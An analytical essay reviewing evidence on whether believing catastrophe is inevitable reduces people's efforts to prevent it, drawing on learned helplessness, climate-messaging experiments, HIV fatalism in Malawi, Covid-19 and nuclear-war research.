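Similar experiments on people used loud noise. As Hiroto and Seligman (1975) recount, Hiroto let one group stop the noise by pressing a button, gave a second group noise it couldn't stop, and gave a third group no noise. He then put everyone in a new situation where they could stop the noise. The second group tended to sit and put up with it, while the other two readily stopped it. Instructions suggesting that the outcome was a matter of chance also made people passive.

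Half a century later, the theory's originators decided that they "got it backwards". Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, argue that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that animals have to learn that they are in control. Prolonged shocks activate brainstem cells that release serotonin, which makes the animal passive and more fearful. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain that when an animal does something that stops the shocks, circuits in its prefrontal cortex detect the control and dampen the brainstem's response.

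This revision weakens the analogy with inevitability beliefs. If the dogs never learned that effort was useless, their passivity doesn't show that such a belief makes anyone give up. The revision also suggests that a small success, such as winning a campaign against a local power station, might help a despairing person more than being persuaded that catastrophe is avoidable. That inference is speculative, because the dogs had received shocks, while most people who read the news haven't yet suffered the catastrophe they expect. The dogs' situation is closer to that of a campaigner who has lost every fight for twenty years.

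The older explanation may still be right about some people, because humans can conclude from an argument that effort is useless, without first trying and failing. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a recent review, still describes human helplessness in roughly those terms. Hiroto's instructions about chance are the best evidence in this tradition that words alone can make people passive, though the worst thing the passive participants faced was noise.

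### Coming to terms with what seems certain

People may also give up because the outcome starts to bother them less. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested this in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. They approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University, and gave each one of five forecasts from an expert group with an impressive record. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's victory would be.

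Republicans liked Gore more and Bush less when the forecast favoured Gore. Democrats also liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose. They liked Bush more when he seemed likely to win, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance. People with no party didn't like the likely winner more or the likely loser less, presumably because they had less at stake.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. The more likely a large increase seemed, the less undesirable they rated it, though they still didn't welcome it. They also rated a large cut as less desirable when it seemed less likely. Probability had no such effect on their ratings of small changes.

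None of these outcomes was certain. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) compared restrictions that were certain with restrictions that were only likely. In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided on lower limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, and that they probably would.

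Students for whom the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than students who knew of no law, while those for whom it was probable viewed them less favourably. Both effects came from the frequent drivers. The second experiment, with 258 US residents, concerned a ban on using mobile phones while driving. People who thought the ban was certain said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, and those who thought it was likely said that it mattered more. It made little difference whether they thought the chance of officials rejecting the ban was "quite small" or "reasonable". Neither reaction appeared when the ban applied to India instead of the United States.

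Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that if she can do nothing about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up". But if there is a chance of beating it, she said, wanting the forbidden thing more will motivate her to fight.

If this carries over to catastrophes, people who believe doom is almost certain could fight to prevent it, while those who believe it is certain give up. A small amount of doubt could then matter more than whether people put the probability of doom at 50% or 90%.

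There are good reasons to be cautious about this. The first experiment had only about 25 people in each group, and its two main comparisons had p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, which is weak evidence. The researchers measured attitudes, not whether anyone protested against the law or obeyed it. The results are also hard to reconcile with the tuition experiment, where students became less hostile to a fee increase that was still uncertain. However, that experiment had no group without a forecast, so even the students given the 80% forecast may have been more hostile than students given none would have been.

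Laurin and colleagues also concede that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise. Human extinction is surely too abhorrent for almost everyone. People can more easily rationalise a smaller loss, such as no longer being able to ski, by deciding that they never cared much for it.

*Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies in which people rationalised changes, including a San Francisco ban on plastic water bottles, more once they took effect. This suggests that people will accept the climate damage they already live with more readily than a disaster they expect in thirty years. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they had little mental capacity to spare. People who read about doom every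 day have their attention drawn to it and have the capacity to think about it, so they may be less likely to accept it.

### Denying the danger

People who can neither prevent a catastrophe nor come to like it can still decide that it isn't real. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire climate messages threaten the belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. For example, it seems unjust that children who did nothing to cause global warming will suffer from it. Feinberg and Willer argued that some people protect their belief in a just world by doubting that the warming is happening.

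Their first experiment measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world. Among those with a strong belief, a dire message reduced scepticism about climate change when it offered solutions and increased it when it did not. Students with a weak belief did not show this pattern.

The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. Kaplan reports in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* that 45 people unscrambled sentences. Half were given sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest were given sentences with the opposite meaning. Everyone then watched two alarming videos, one showing a train speeding towards a small girl. Afterwards, those who had unscrambled the hopeful sentences were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

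Those differences are large for such a light intervention, and with about 22 people in each group they could easily be exaggerated. Psychologists have also struggled to replicate many other effects of unscrambling sentences. Willer and Feinberg themselves came to think the original experiments were too small. Partly for that reason, and partly because public opinion had since changed, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*. The 2011 experiments are therefore interesting mainly for the mechanism they suggest, and are a poor basis for telling campaigners to avoid dire messages.

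If the mechanism is real, it also makes polls on doomism harder to interpret. A hopeless message could turn some listeners into doomists and others into sceptics, and a poll that counted only the doomists would miss the message's effect on the sceptics.

### Which comes first, the belief or the inaction?

In all these explanations, people's beliefs about the danger affect what they do, but what they want to do could instead shape their beliefs. An article on Resilience, a website about sustainability, includes the joke that if we are all doomed, it may not matter if I buy a Hummer. A person who already wants the Hummer has a motive to decide that we are doomed. "It's too late" is a more respectable excuse than "I don't want to pay for it", and the person may sincerely believe it.

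A survey showing that doomists do less isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Kay and colleagues faced the same problem. Earlier studies had found that people tend to rate likely events as more desirable, with correlations between about 0.4 and 0.54. Expecting an event might make people want it more, or the causation might run the other way. In 1960, the psychologist William McGuire had dealt with this problem by changing how likely people thought an event was and then measuring whether they came to want it more. Kay and colleagues did the same using false election forecasts.

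Researchers would need two experiments to study inevitability beliefs. In the first, they would randomly choose half of a group of doomists to read accurate evidence that people can still prevent the catastrophe. The evidence should not change how bad participants think the catastrophe would be, since that change could also explain the result. The researchers would then give everyone some money and measure how much they donated to prevention, which is better evidence than asking what they intend to do.

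The second experiment would change the cost of acting instead. The researchers would tell half the participants at the start that they will later be asked to donate part of their payment to help prevent the catastrophe. They would not mention a donation to the other half. If people expecting the request are more likely to say that it is too late, some of them are using the belief as an excuse.

Suppose a survey finds that 20% of doomists donate, compared with 50% of other people. Suppose also that in the first experiment, the evidence persuades 30% of the doomists who read it that catastrophe is avoidable, and the share of readers who donate rises from 20% to 23%. If the evidence affects donations only by changing that belief, the three-point rise comes entirely from the 30% who changed their minds, so losing the belief raised their donation rate by ten points ($3/0.30$). The belief would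 then account for about a third of the 30-point gap, provided that the people who changed their minds are typical of doomists. The rest could come from excuses, or from something that causes both the belief and the inaction, such as depression or distrust of politicians.

By following the same people over several years, researchers could see whether the belief or the inaction tends to appear first. But someone who has privately decided to do nothing may adopt the belief as an excuse before a survey records any inaction, and depression could affect both, one sooner than the other. The experiments are more convincing, but they have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23%.

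## Do people who think it is too late for the climate do less?

Surveys suggest that people who think it is too late for the climate do less, although climate sceptics can also agree with many of the survey questions. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change*, used two cross-national surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People were more likely to have changed their behaviour, and more willing to pay to address climate change, if they saw it as dangerous, and less so if they thought it was unstoppable. The strength of the link between perceived danger and action also depended on whether people thought climate change was unstoppable, as the fear-appeal models would predict.

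Mayer and Smith chose one broad measure of behaviour instead of asking about particular actions, because people in poorer countries may be unable to buy solar panels however much they care. The broad measure makes countries easier to compare, but it can't distinguish someone who has started recycling from someone who has given up flying.

As with the poll questions discussed earlier, some of the people who agree that climate change is unstoppable are probably sceptics, who have a reason not to pay for climate policy. Even a few sceptics can make doomists look much less active than they are. Suppose that 20% of a population agree that climate change is unstoppable. Half of this group doubt that humans cause it, and 10% of those doubters would pay higher taxes for climate policy. The other half think it is too late, and 45% of them would pay, compared with 50% of everyone else. A pollster would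 find that 27.5% of the people who agree would pay, which is 22.5 points below the rest of the population. But thinking it is too late would account for a gap of only five points. Adjusting for how dangerous people think climate change is reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a person can fear floods and still believe that nature causes them.

### Pessimists and fatalists

A study based on two national surveys of Americans from 2013, described in Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), comes closer to separating these groups. It distinguished "constructive" doubt about whether people will act from "fatalistic" doubt about whether they can affect the climate at all. In the terms used earlier, constructive doubters think catastrophe is likely, while fatalistic doubters think effort makes no difference.

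In the April survey, 674 people who accepted that global warming is happening were asked to say in their own words what made them hopeful or doubtful that it can be reduced. The most common reasons for doubt were that other people don't care enough (25% of those who answered) and that people or companies are greedy (18%). Another 10% said that the climate was in the hands of nature or God, and only 6%, or fewer than 30 people, said that it was too late. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say this, so doomists are not necessarily despairing environmentalists.

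The researchers then turned the answers into statements and put them to a new sample in December, leaving out anyone who was very sure that global warming isn't happening. They asked the remaining 1,310 people how much they supported six climate policies, and how likely they would be to take each of 14 actions, such as signing a petition or writing to an official, if someone they liked and respected asked them to. The numbers below are standardised. For example, people one standard deviation higher in fatalistic doubt were 0.29 standard deviations less willing to act, holding the other three beliefs constant.

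| Belief | Example | Policy support | Willingness to act politically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late, or humans can't fight Mother Nature | −0.25 | −0.29 |

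People who expected humanity to fail were slightly more willing to act than optimists, while people who thought failure was unavoidable were clearly less willing. The two beliefs were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Studies that group both kinds of people together as "hopeless" will tend to find no link between hopelessness and willingness to act, because the opposite associations partly cancel out.

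The survey also suggests that pessimism motivates people only if they have some hope. Among people with above-average constructive hope, those who doubted that others would act were noticeably more willing to act themselves, while among people with little constructive hope, such doubt made roughly no difference. This fits the earlier argument that the reason to act comes from how much a serious effort would lower the probability of catastrophe (from $p_0$ to $p_1$). But the pattern did not appear for policy support, and the researchers describe the test as exploratory.

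The finding about fatalists is less informative than it looks, because the scale for fatalistic doubt combined "It's already too late" with statements about Mother Nature. Scores on this scale correlated strongly (0.64) with false hope, such as the belief that there is no need to worry because nature will take care of the problem. People who expect disaster whatever anyone does should reject that belief, but people who think humans cannot influence the climate could easily hold both attitudes. Many of those who scored high on fatalistic doubt were therefore probably mild sceptics, even though the researchers had already removed the firm ones.

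The effect of 0.29 is also modest in practice, about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale from "definitely would not" to "definitely would". Brittany Bloodhart, one of the researchers, pointed out to Undark that the survey measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did.

### Does more hope lead to more action?

If hopelessness stops people from acting, giving them hope should help. *Hopium or empowering hope* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and "climate engagement", which includes personal behaviour, activism, support for policies and wanting to learn more. On average, hopeful people were a little more engaged (a correlation of 0.18), but the results varied so much that a new study would be expected to find a correlation anywhere between −0.36 and 0.63.

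Much of this variation depended on what people were hopeful about. Engagement had a correlation of 0.40 with hope about actions people could take, alone or with others, and −0.40 with hope based on the idea that climate change isn't a serious problem or will solve itself. Questions that asked only whether people felt hopeful about climate change mixed these two kinds of hope, and their correlation with engagement was 0.13.

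The purely correlational studies all measured hope and engagement at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Joining a campaign might well make people hopeful. The experiments are more useful here, but they found only a small effect. Across 33 attempts to raise hope, engagement rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which would put about 53% of the people who got the hopeful treatment above the comparison group's average.

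The messages raised hope by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, which is a fair amount for a short text or video. If hope affects engagement as strongly as the correlation of 0.18 suggests, a rise of that size should increase engagement by about 0.06, close to what the experiments found. But if hope were responsible, the messages that raised it most should also have raised engagement most. After Geiger and colleagues removed one unusual study, the relationship was slightly negative. The hopeful messages that worked may have done so for some other reason, such as telling people what to do.

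The twelve messages that came closest to countering doomism told people that society could still deal with climate change. Their average effect was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was larger for two messages about what individuals could contribute (0.18) and for two longer experiences, such as a training programme or a computer simulation (0.49). These results are promising, but two studies of each kind are too few to rely on, and longer programmes differ from short messages in many ways besides the hope they offer.

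Inevitability beliefs could matter even though the average effect was only 0.05. Most people in these experiments probably already thought that society could deal with climate change, so the message had nothing to correct. Suppose one reader in ten thinks it is too late and the message changes the minds of three in ten of them, which is 3% of all readers. Even if each of those people became one standard deviation more engaged, the average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A better experiment would recruit only people who think it is too late.

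### What do gloomy messages change?

People who warn against "doom and gloom" often treat three kinds of message as one. The first describes familiar facts in a more frightening way. The second tells people that the risk is higher than they thought, which raises $p_0$ and gives them more reason to act if effort still helps. The third tells them that it is too late, which closes the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ and removes that reason. Most experiments have tested only the first two, often together, so they are much weaker evidence about doomism than their publicity implies.

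In the largest experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Other researchers had proposed the messages and exercises and helped to choose them. Each participant got one of the eleven or, in the control group, a passage from *Great Expectations*.

Participants in the doom group rated how they felt about climate change before and after reading alarming facts illustrated with pictures. The text claimed that people who worry about polar bears and rising seas "are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". This would make most readers think the danger is greater than they had realised, but the published extracts don't say that nothing can prevent it.

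| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Best result against the control group | Result of the doom message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements rated from 0 to 100 | 2.3 points, from describing harm close to home | No clear effect |
| Policy support | Nine policies rated from 0 to 100 | 2.6 points, from writing a letter to a future adult | No clear effect overall, but a fall among people with low to middling belief |
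| Sharing information | Willing or unwilling to post a tip on social media | 12.1%, from the doom message | A rise of 12.1% (between 9.8% and 14.6%) |
| Planting trees | Zero to eight pages of a dull task, each of which paid for a tree | No message beat the control group | Fewer trees |

The tree-planting task is the best measure of the four because it required effort and paid for real trees. Participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and could stop whenever they liked. They completed an average of 5.2 of the eight pages, and half completed all eight.

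Members of the team wrote in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action* that doom messages can "induce helplessness", and suggested that individual actions might seem futile when the stakes are enormous. Two of the researchers made a stronger claim in Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), writing that the doom message was the worst of all for motivating action and that people "withdraw or disengage".

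This explanation is possible, but the experiment better supports another, which is that some treatments left people less time to plant trees. The treatments that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete. Tree planting always came last, so someone who had set aside fifteen minutes for the survey would have had less time for it after a long exercise. Writing a letter about one's climate efforts, for a small child to read as an adult, increased policy support more than any other treatment in the tournament, but it also reduced tree planting. In an analysis that separated people by their initial beliefs, a message that there was still "a window of opportunity" and that campaigners had won before apparently reduced tree planting too. That message seems unlikely to have made people feel helpless.

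When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each treatment, some of the negative effects remained. They list helplessness as only one of several possible explanations. The adjustment is imperfect, because diligent people may both spend longer on a message and plant more trees.

The sharing result also fits poorly with the helplessness explanation. The researchers asked people whether they would share a tip that cutting meat and dairy from two meals a day would reduce food-related emissions by 60%. Those who had read the doom message were keener to share it than any other group, but if the message had convinced them that individual action was futile, they should have been less keen to recommend a change of diet to their friends. However, saying that one will post something is easy, and the result excludes the third of participants who don't use social media.

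The experiment collected data that could help settle this. Participants in the doom group rated how helpless they felt before and after the message. If helplessness was the problem, those who felt much more helpless afterwards should have planted fewer trees than those who didn't, even among people who spent the same amount of time on the message. This comparison wouldn't be conclusive, since people who are easily discouraged may differ in other ways, but it would be better evidence than the total number of trees.

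The doom message most clearly reduced policy support among people who were not already convinced that climate change is a serious problem. Doubters may decide that an alarming text is exaggerated. This gives campaigners a reason to be careful with such messages, but the drop in support isn't resignation, because these people were never convinced that catastrophe was coming.

### Good news and unhappy endings

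Other experiments have found that pessimistic messages motivate people more than optimistic ones. In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether news of this progress encourages people. In the study, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to help reduce emissions.

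Hornsey and Fielding found no sign that good news made people feel more capable of solving the problem, though supporters of hopeful messages had expected it to. They did find signs of complacency. But their main comparison was between good news and bad news, so it doesn't show that good news makes people less motivated than they would be with no news.

The result is also compatible with the idea that doomism makes people give up, because news that emissions are still growing suggests that the danger is greater, not that it is unavoidable.

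Only a few experiments have included a message that it is too late. One was the last of three American experiments on how a climate appeal should end. The first two compared optimistic endings with pessimistic ones that said things could still be turned around. In the first, 200 people read an article, and those who got the pessimistic ending rated the risk from global warming at 5.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.20 for the optimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video whose last six seconds the researchers had edited to be optimistic or pessimistic, then read the matching ending. The ratings were 5.56 for the pessimistic version and 5.17 for the optimistic one. Both differences are small, and the first could be due to chance ($p = 0.055$).

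The third experiment added a fatalistic ending, which said it was too late to turn things around. The researchers randomly assigned 1,115 Americans from a nationally representative panel to one of the three endings and asked whether they agreed that "my actions have an influence on climate change". The answers were practically the same in all three groups. With about 370 people in each, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the four-point scale, so a large effect is unlikely.

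This is the most direct evidence on whether a fatalistic message makes people feel that their actions are useless, and it suggests that a single message does not. But the evidence has two limitations. Readers rated the fatalistic ending as only slightly more negative than the pessimistic one (2.98 against 3.36), and the researchers did not report checking whether it convinced anyone that it was too late. They also measured a belief about personal influence rather than behaviour, and a person could keep believing that their own emissions matter a little while deciding that the outcome no longer justifies the effort.

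The researchers were more optimistic and concluded that pessimistic endings increase people's belief in their own influence, even when the message is fatalistic. They reasoned that both pessimistic endings made people feel more strongly, and that people who felt more strongly were more likely to believe that their actions mattered. But the pessimistic endings did not increase this belief overall. People who already care about climate change probably react more strongly to any message about it and also believe that their actions matter, which could explain the link between emotion and belief even if the emotion had no effect.

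Experiments on gloomy messages are therefore less contradictory than they seem. Rode and Ditto (2021), reviewing research on emotion and climate change, cite several in which pessimistic or frightening messages raised motivation or made people think the risk was greater. Such results are expected if most readers still think effort helps, but they don't show what happens when readers stop thinking so.

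Experiments with a single text or video also can't show how people react to years of bad news. *Can you picture it* (Troy, 2025) describes a continuing debate about whether a steady stream of fear keeps people motivated or overwhelms them. Only three of the 24 experiments that Geiger and colleagues reviewed measured engagement later, rather than immediately after the treatment. Someone who has read about collapsing ice sheets every week for ten years may react differently from a participant who reads about them for five minutes, and is presumably more likely to be a doomist in the first place.

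### Which kinds of action does the belief affect?

Someone who thinks it is too late might give up on flying less, voting for climate policies or going to protests. These need not change together, and results from the December 2013 survey hint that they don't. People who disagreed that "the actions of a single individual won't make any difference" were more willing to take political action themselves (0.13), but only slightly more supportive of climate policies (0.07). People who thought that nobody can affect the climate scored lower on both. So losing faith in one's own influence may do little harm to support for laws, whereas losing faith in everyone's influence might do more. This comparison is tentative because the scale for the second belief probably counts many sceptics as holding it.

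The main evidence that fatalism affects private behaviour and willingness to pay is Mayer and Smith's correlation. The tree-planting experiment, which is sometimes cited as support, used a frightening message rather than a fatalistic one. The 2013 survey and the tournament both suggest that if fatalism and gloom reduce support for climate policy, they do so most among people who have doubts about climate change itself.

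Geiger and colleagues found no clear difference in how strongly hope was related to private behaviour, public action and policy support. They also found no clear difference between stated intentions and actual behaviour, but only five of the studies measured actual behaviour, so the comparison can't rule out a sizeable difference. Only one study looked at climate activists, whose despair would harm the movement most.

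The evidence is thinnest for protest. In two experiments, researchers asked people to imagine either a utopian society that had adapted to climate change or a dystopian one. Imagining utopia made people more hopeful, and hopeful people were more inclined to take collective action. In one of the experiments, imagining dystopia seemed to have a similar effect through fear. These are again indirect effects, which can appear even when a treatment has no overall effect. The experiments also measured intentions rather than actions. And some people join climate marches without any hope of success.

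*Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025), a trial registered before data collection, should provide more evidence about protest. The researchers plan to survey 10,000 Americans through YouGov and follow up later. One group will read about the damage that the UN climate panel projects. Another will read about the damage together with projections of economic and population growth, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that humanity is finished. Each group has its own control group. The researchers will then measure support for cheap and costly policies and approval of protests up to and including civil disobedience. Participants will also choose between keeping a bonus and spending it on cutting emissions. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results, and the trial is due to end in January 2027.

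Bilén and colleagues predict that information about damage will raise support for moderate measures without affecting support for extreme ones, and that adding the growth projections will lower support for extreme ones. If the projections do have that effect, exaggerated expectations of doom are helping to sustain support for fossil fuel bans and civil disobedience, and correcting them would make people less radical rather than more active. If the fuller information instead raises support for costly action, that would suggest some people had been holding back because they thought it was already too late.

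The trial may be unable to detect either result. It can reliably detect a difference between the two kinds of information only if that difference is about 5.7 percentage points or more, and the best message in the 63-country tournament raised policy support by 2.6 points, though on a different scale. Like most of the earlier experiments, the trial also changes how bad people expect the future to be, but does not directly change whether they think anything can improve it.

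*Wired to fail*, an experiment on the programme of the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, comes closer to testing fatalism. It examines the popular claim that evolution has left people unable to respond to distant, abstract threats, a claim that makes failure to act on climate change seem natural and unavoidable. The researchers planned to give some participants a text making this claim, others a text about successful climate campaigns, and the rest an unrelated text. They would then measure fatalism, belief in collective efficacy, policy support and intentions to act. The experiment was planned for spring 2026, and the abstract doesn't report any results.

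If people who read that inaction is natural become more fatalistic and less willing to act than the control group, that would be better evidence that fatalism itself reduces effort than any of the surveys provide. It would not be conclusive, because the text also gives readers a flattering excuse by blaming evolution. If they become more fatalistic but support climate policy as much as before, the correlations in the surveys are probably due more to sceptics and people making excuses than to despair. If the text doesn't make anyone more fatalistic, the experiment can't show what effect fatalism has, however the participants answer the other questions.

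## Do nuclear fear, epidemics and end-times religion show the same pattern?

The experiments on climate messages mostly change how bad people expect the future to be. Economists who study epidemics have come closer to changing whether people think they can escape a bad outcome. The best evidence that fatalism makes people careless comes from a study of HIV in Malawi.

The economists' explanation is called rational fatalism: if infection seems certain, one more precaution buys nothing. Suppose that each exposure to a disease carries a probability $x$ of infection. Suppose also that a person can't avoid $m$ exposures, either because they have already happened or because some accident, such as a torn condom, will bring them about. Choosing to take the risk once more raises the person's total chance of infection by

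$$x(1-x)^m$$

Here $x$ is the danger of the extra exposure, and $(1-x)^m$ is the chance that the person would otherwise have escaped. With four unavoidable exposures, the formula gives these results:

| Risk from each exposure | Chance of infection from the four unavoidable exposures | Increase from a fifth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 34.4% | 6.56 |
| 20% | 59.0% | 8.19 |
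| 50% | 93.8% | 3.13 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.009 |

A moderately infectious disease gives people more reason to be careful than a mildly infectious one, but an extremely infectious disease gives them almost none. The comparison is the same as between $p_0$ and $p_1$. As a disease becomes more infectious, the gap between careless and careful people's chances of infection first widens, then closes as infection becomes almost certain for both groups.

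### An experiment on fatalists

Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death*, looked for rational fatalists in the Zomba district of southern Malawi. The chance of catching HIV from one unprotected act with an infected partner is about 1 in 1,000, but people who had received no information from him put it at 74% on average. Schools probably contributed to this overestimate, since a secondary-school textbook described a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

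In 2012 his interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults in 70 villages. In half of the villages, chosen at random, they then explained that a person who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. One to four months later they interviewed 1,292 of the same people again and went through the previous seven days with each of them to count how often they had had sex.

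News that HIV is hard to catch should make most people less careful, and sexual activity rose by about 11% on average. Fatalists should become more careful, because learning that they are probably not doomed gives them a reason to protect themselves. Among the tenth of respondents who began with the most extreme beliefs about the risk, sexual activity fell by 49%, or about 0.8 acts a week.

This is close to the experiment needed to study doomism, in which people who think disaster is unavoidable learn that it isn't. It was also a tougher test, because seeing each act as far less dangerous should have made the fatalists less careful too, but they became more careful.

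They also became more willing to find out whether they had HIV. In villages that got no information, fatalists were less likely than others to report taking a test. The information raised fatalists' reported testing rate by about 25 percentage points. *Asking God about the date you will die*, an earlier interview study in rural Malawi, had found that people avoided tests because they expected to test positive, then decline and die. The size of the increase is doubtful, though, because people in Zomba have reported more than four times as many tests as official records show.

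The main result depends on only 112 people, who told an interviewer about their sex lives. Kerwin randomly assigned who received the information, but not who held fatalistic beliefs, so the fatalists may have reacted differently for some other reason. For example, they were older than their neighbours and had been sexually active for longer. He adjusted for these differences and the effect remained.

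He identified the fatalists by multiplying two beliefs, how easily HIV spreads and how many attractive local people have it. When he separated them, the pattern came from the second belief, although the information he gave participants was about the first. This weakens his result less than it might seem, because nearly half of the sample thought a single exposure was certain to infect them, so the first belief could do little to distinguish people. But the fatalists may have been mainly people who thought HIV was widespread, rather than people who thought it was very infectious.

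Fatalism was also rarer than the formula predicts. The median person in the control group thought that one unprotected act with a randomly chosen partner carried a 40% chance of infection. At that rate, seven acts would make infection 97% likely, so most of the sample should have been fatalists. Only the tenth with the highest risk estimates behaved that way, which puts the turning point above 80%. One possible reason is that most respondents were married, and repeated acts with the same uninfected spouse are not separate risks. Another, suggested by Kerwin, is that people think they are safe up to some number of exposures and certain to be infected after that.

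Most people with very exaggerated fears were not fatalists. This fits the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, in which people came to accept restrictions that were certain but resisted those that were only likely.

A second Malawian experiment supports the idea less directly. In *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) gave adults aged 45 and over accurate information about death rates, because Malawians tend to be too pessimistic about how long they will live. A year later, participants took fewer sexual risks and invested more in farming. The farming result suggests that people plan further ahead when they expect to be alive. Participants may also have taken fewer sexual risks because they learned that people with HIV live longer, which makes any new partner more likely to have it.

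### Covid-19

Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain at the end of March 2020. They told one group that a person with Covid-19 typically infects two others, told a second group that the figure was five, and gave a third group no figure. Both figures were estimates by epidemiologists.

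Participants' initial estimates were much higher, averaging about 28. Afterwards the average was 21 among people who had read "two", 26 among those who had read "five", and 29 among the rest. The experiment therefore compares groups that all had exaggerated fears, some slightly more than others.

The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less careful they said they would be. For each extra person they expected a patient to infect, they were 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk, and 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands often. People who read that a patient infects five others gave estimates about five people higher than those who read "two", so reading the higher number lowered these intentions by roughly 2.5 and 1.3 points. It had no clear effect on willingness to work from home.

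Akesson and colleagues call this the "fatalism effect", but it fits rational fatalism less well than the Malawian result does. Under that theory, people who started with fairly low estimates should have become more careful after hearing the higher figure, and only those with very high estimates should have given up. But when the researchers split participants by their initial estimates, almost all of the effects on caution were negative. The exception was handwashing among people with the highest initial estimates, who should have been the most fatalistic. The groups were small, so this could be chance.

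Discouragement might explain the result just as well. People who thought the virus was more infectious were also less optimistic about their own future, and gloomy people may neglect precautions without believing them useless. The study also measured only what people said they would do, in a month when the rules were changing daily.

People can partly protect themselves against both diseases, but not against a global catastrophe. The formula still applies to a catastrophe if other people's decisions replace unavoidable exposures. Suppose that ten laboratories each have an independent 50% chance of releasing a lethal pathogen. Closing one lowers the chance of a release only from 99.9% to 99.8%, so anyone who can influence just one laboratory has good reason to be fatalistic. A treaty that closed nine would lower the chance to 50%.

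### Preventing nuclear war or surviving it

Nuclear war is an older example of a danger that nobody can prevent alone. In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared campaigners against nuclear weapons with survivalists, who stored food and prepared shelters. Both groups took the danger seriously, but the campaigners tended to believe that people could prevent a war and the survivalists that they could live through one.

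The survivalists show that people who think a catastrophe is inevitable can still act. Someone who is certain that war will come, but thinks a well-stocked cellar will save their family, has a strong reason to stock the cellar and no reason to protest. A researcher who counted only protests would record this person as resigned. Believing that war can be neither prevented nor survived is what should make people give up altogether. Human extinction is by definition not survivable, so people who think it is inevitable can't prepare for it in the same way, though they could perhaps try to delay it.

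Tyler and McGraw's comparison doesn't show that people's beliefs came before their actions. Members of a peace group constantly hear that war is preventable, and a man who has spent his savings on a shelter has a motive to think it will work.

Most people did neither. Susan Fiske, another American psychologist, reviewed the research in 1987 and described a typical citizen who expected to die if a nuclear war came and favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons, but seldom thought about the subject and took no action. This inaction need not have been resignation, because the typical citizen didn't regard war as certain or even very likely, and it is easy to do nothing about a danger that rarely comes to mind. People may also doubt that a letter to a politician will matter, which is a judgement about their own influence, not about whether war is unavoidable. The campaigners stood out partly because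 they were more confident that political action works.

If most people do nothing about nuclear war, believing it is inevitable can't reduce their activity much. A survey would need many campaigners to detect any reduction, and ordinary samples contain few. The same problem applies to climate change and AI, where campaigners are also a small minority.

Expecting a war might affect private plans more than political ones. People save for retirement because they expect to live long enough to retire. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a war that would kill them. Their chance of surviving the next 30 years without such a war is then $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, so money saved for that date is worth little more than half what it would be without the risk. If they lower their estimate to 0.5% a year, the chance rises to 86%.

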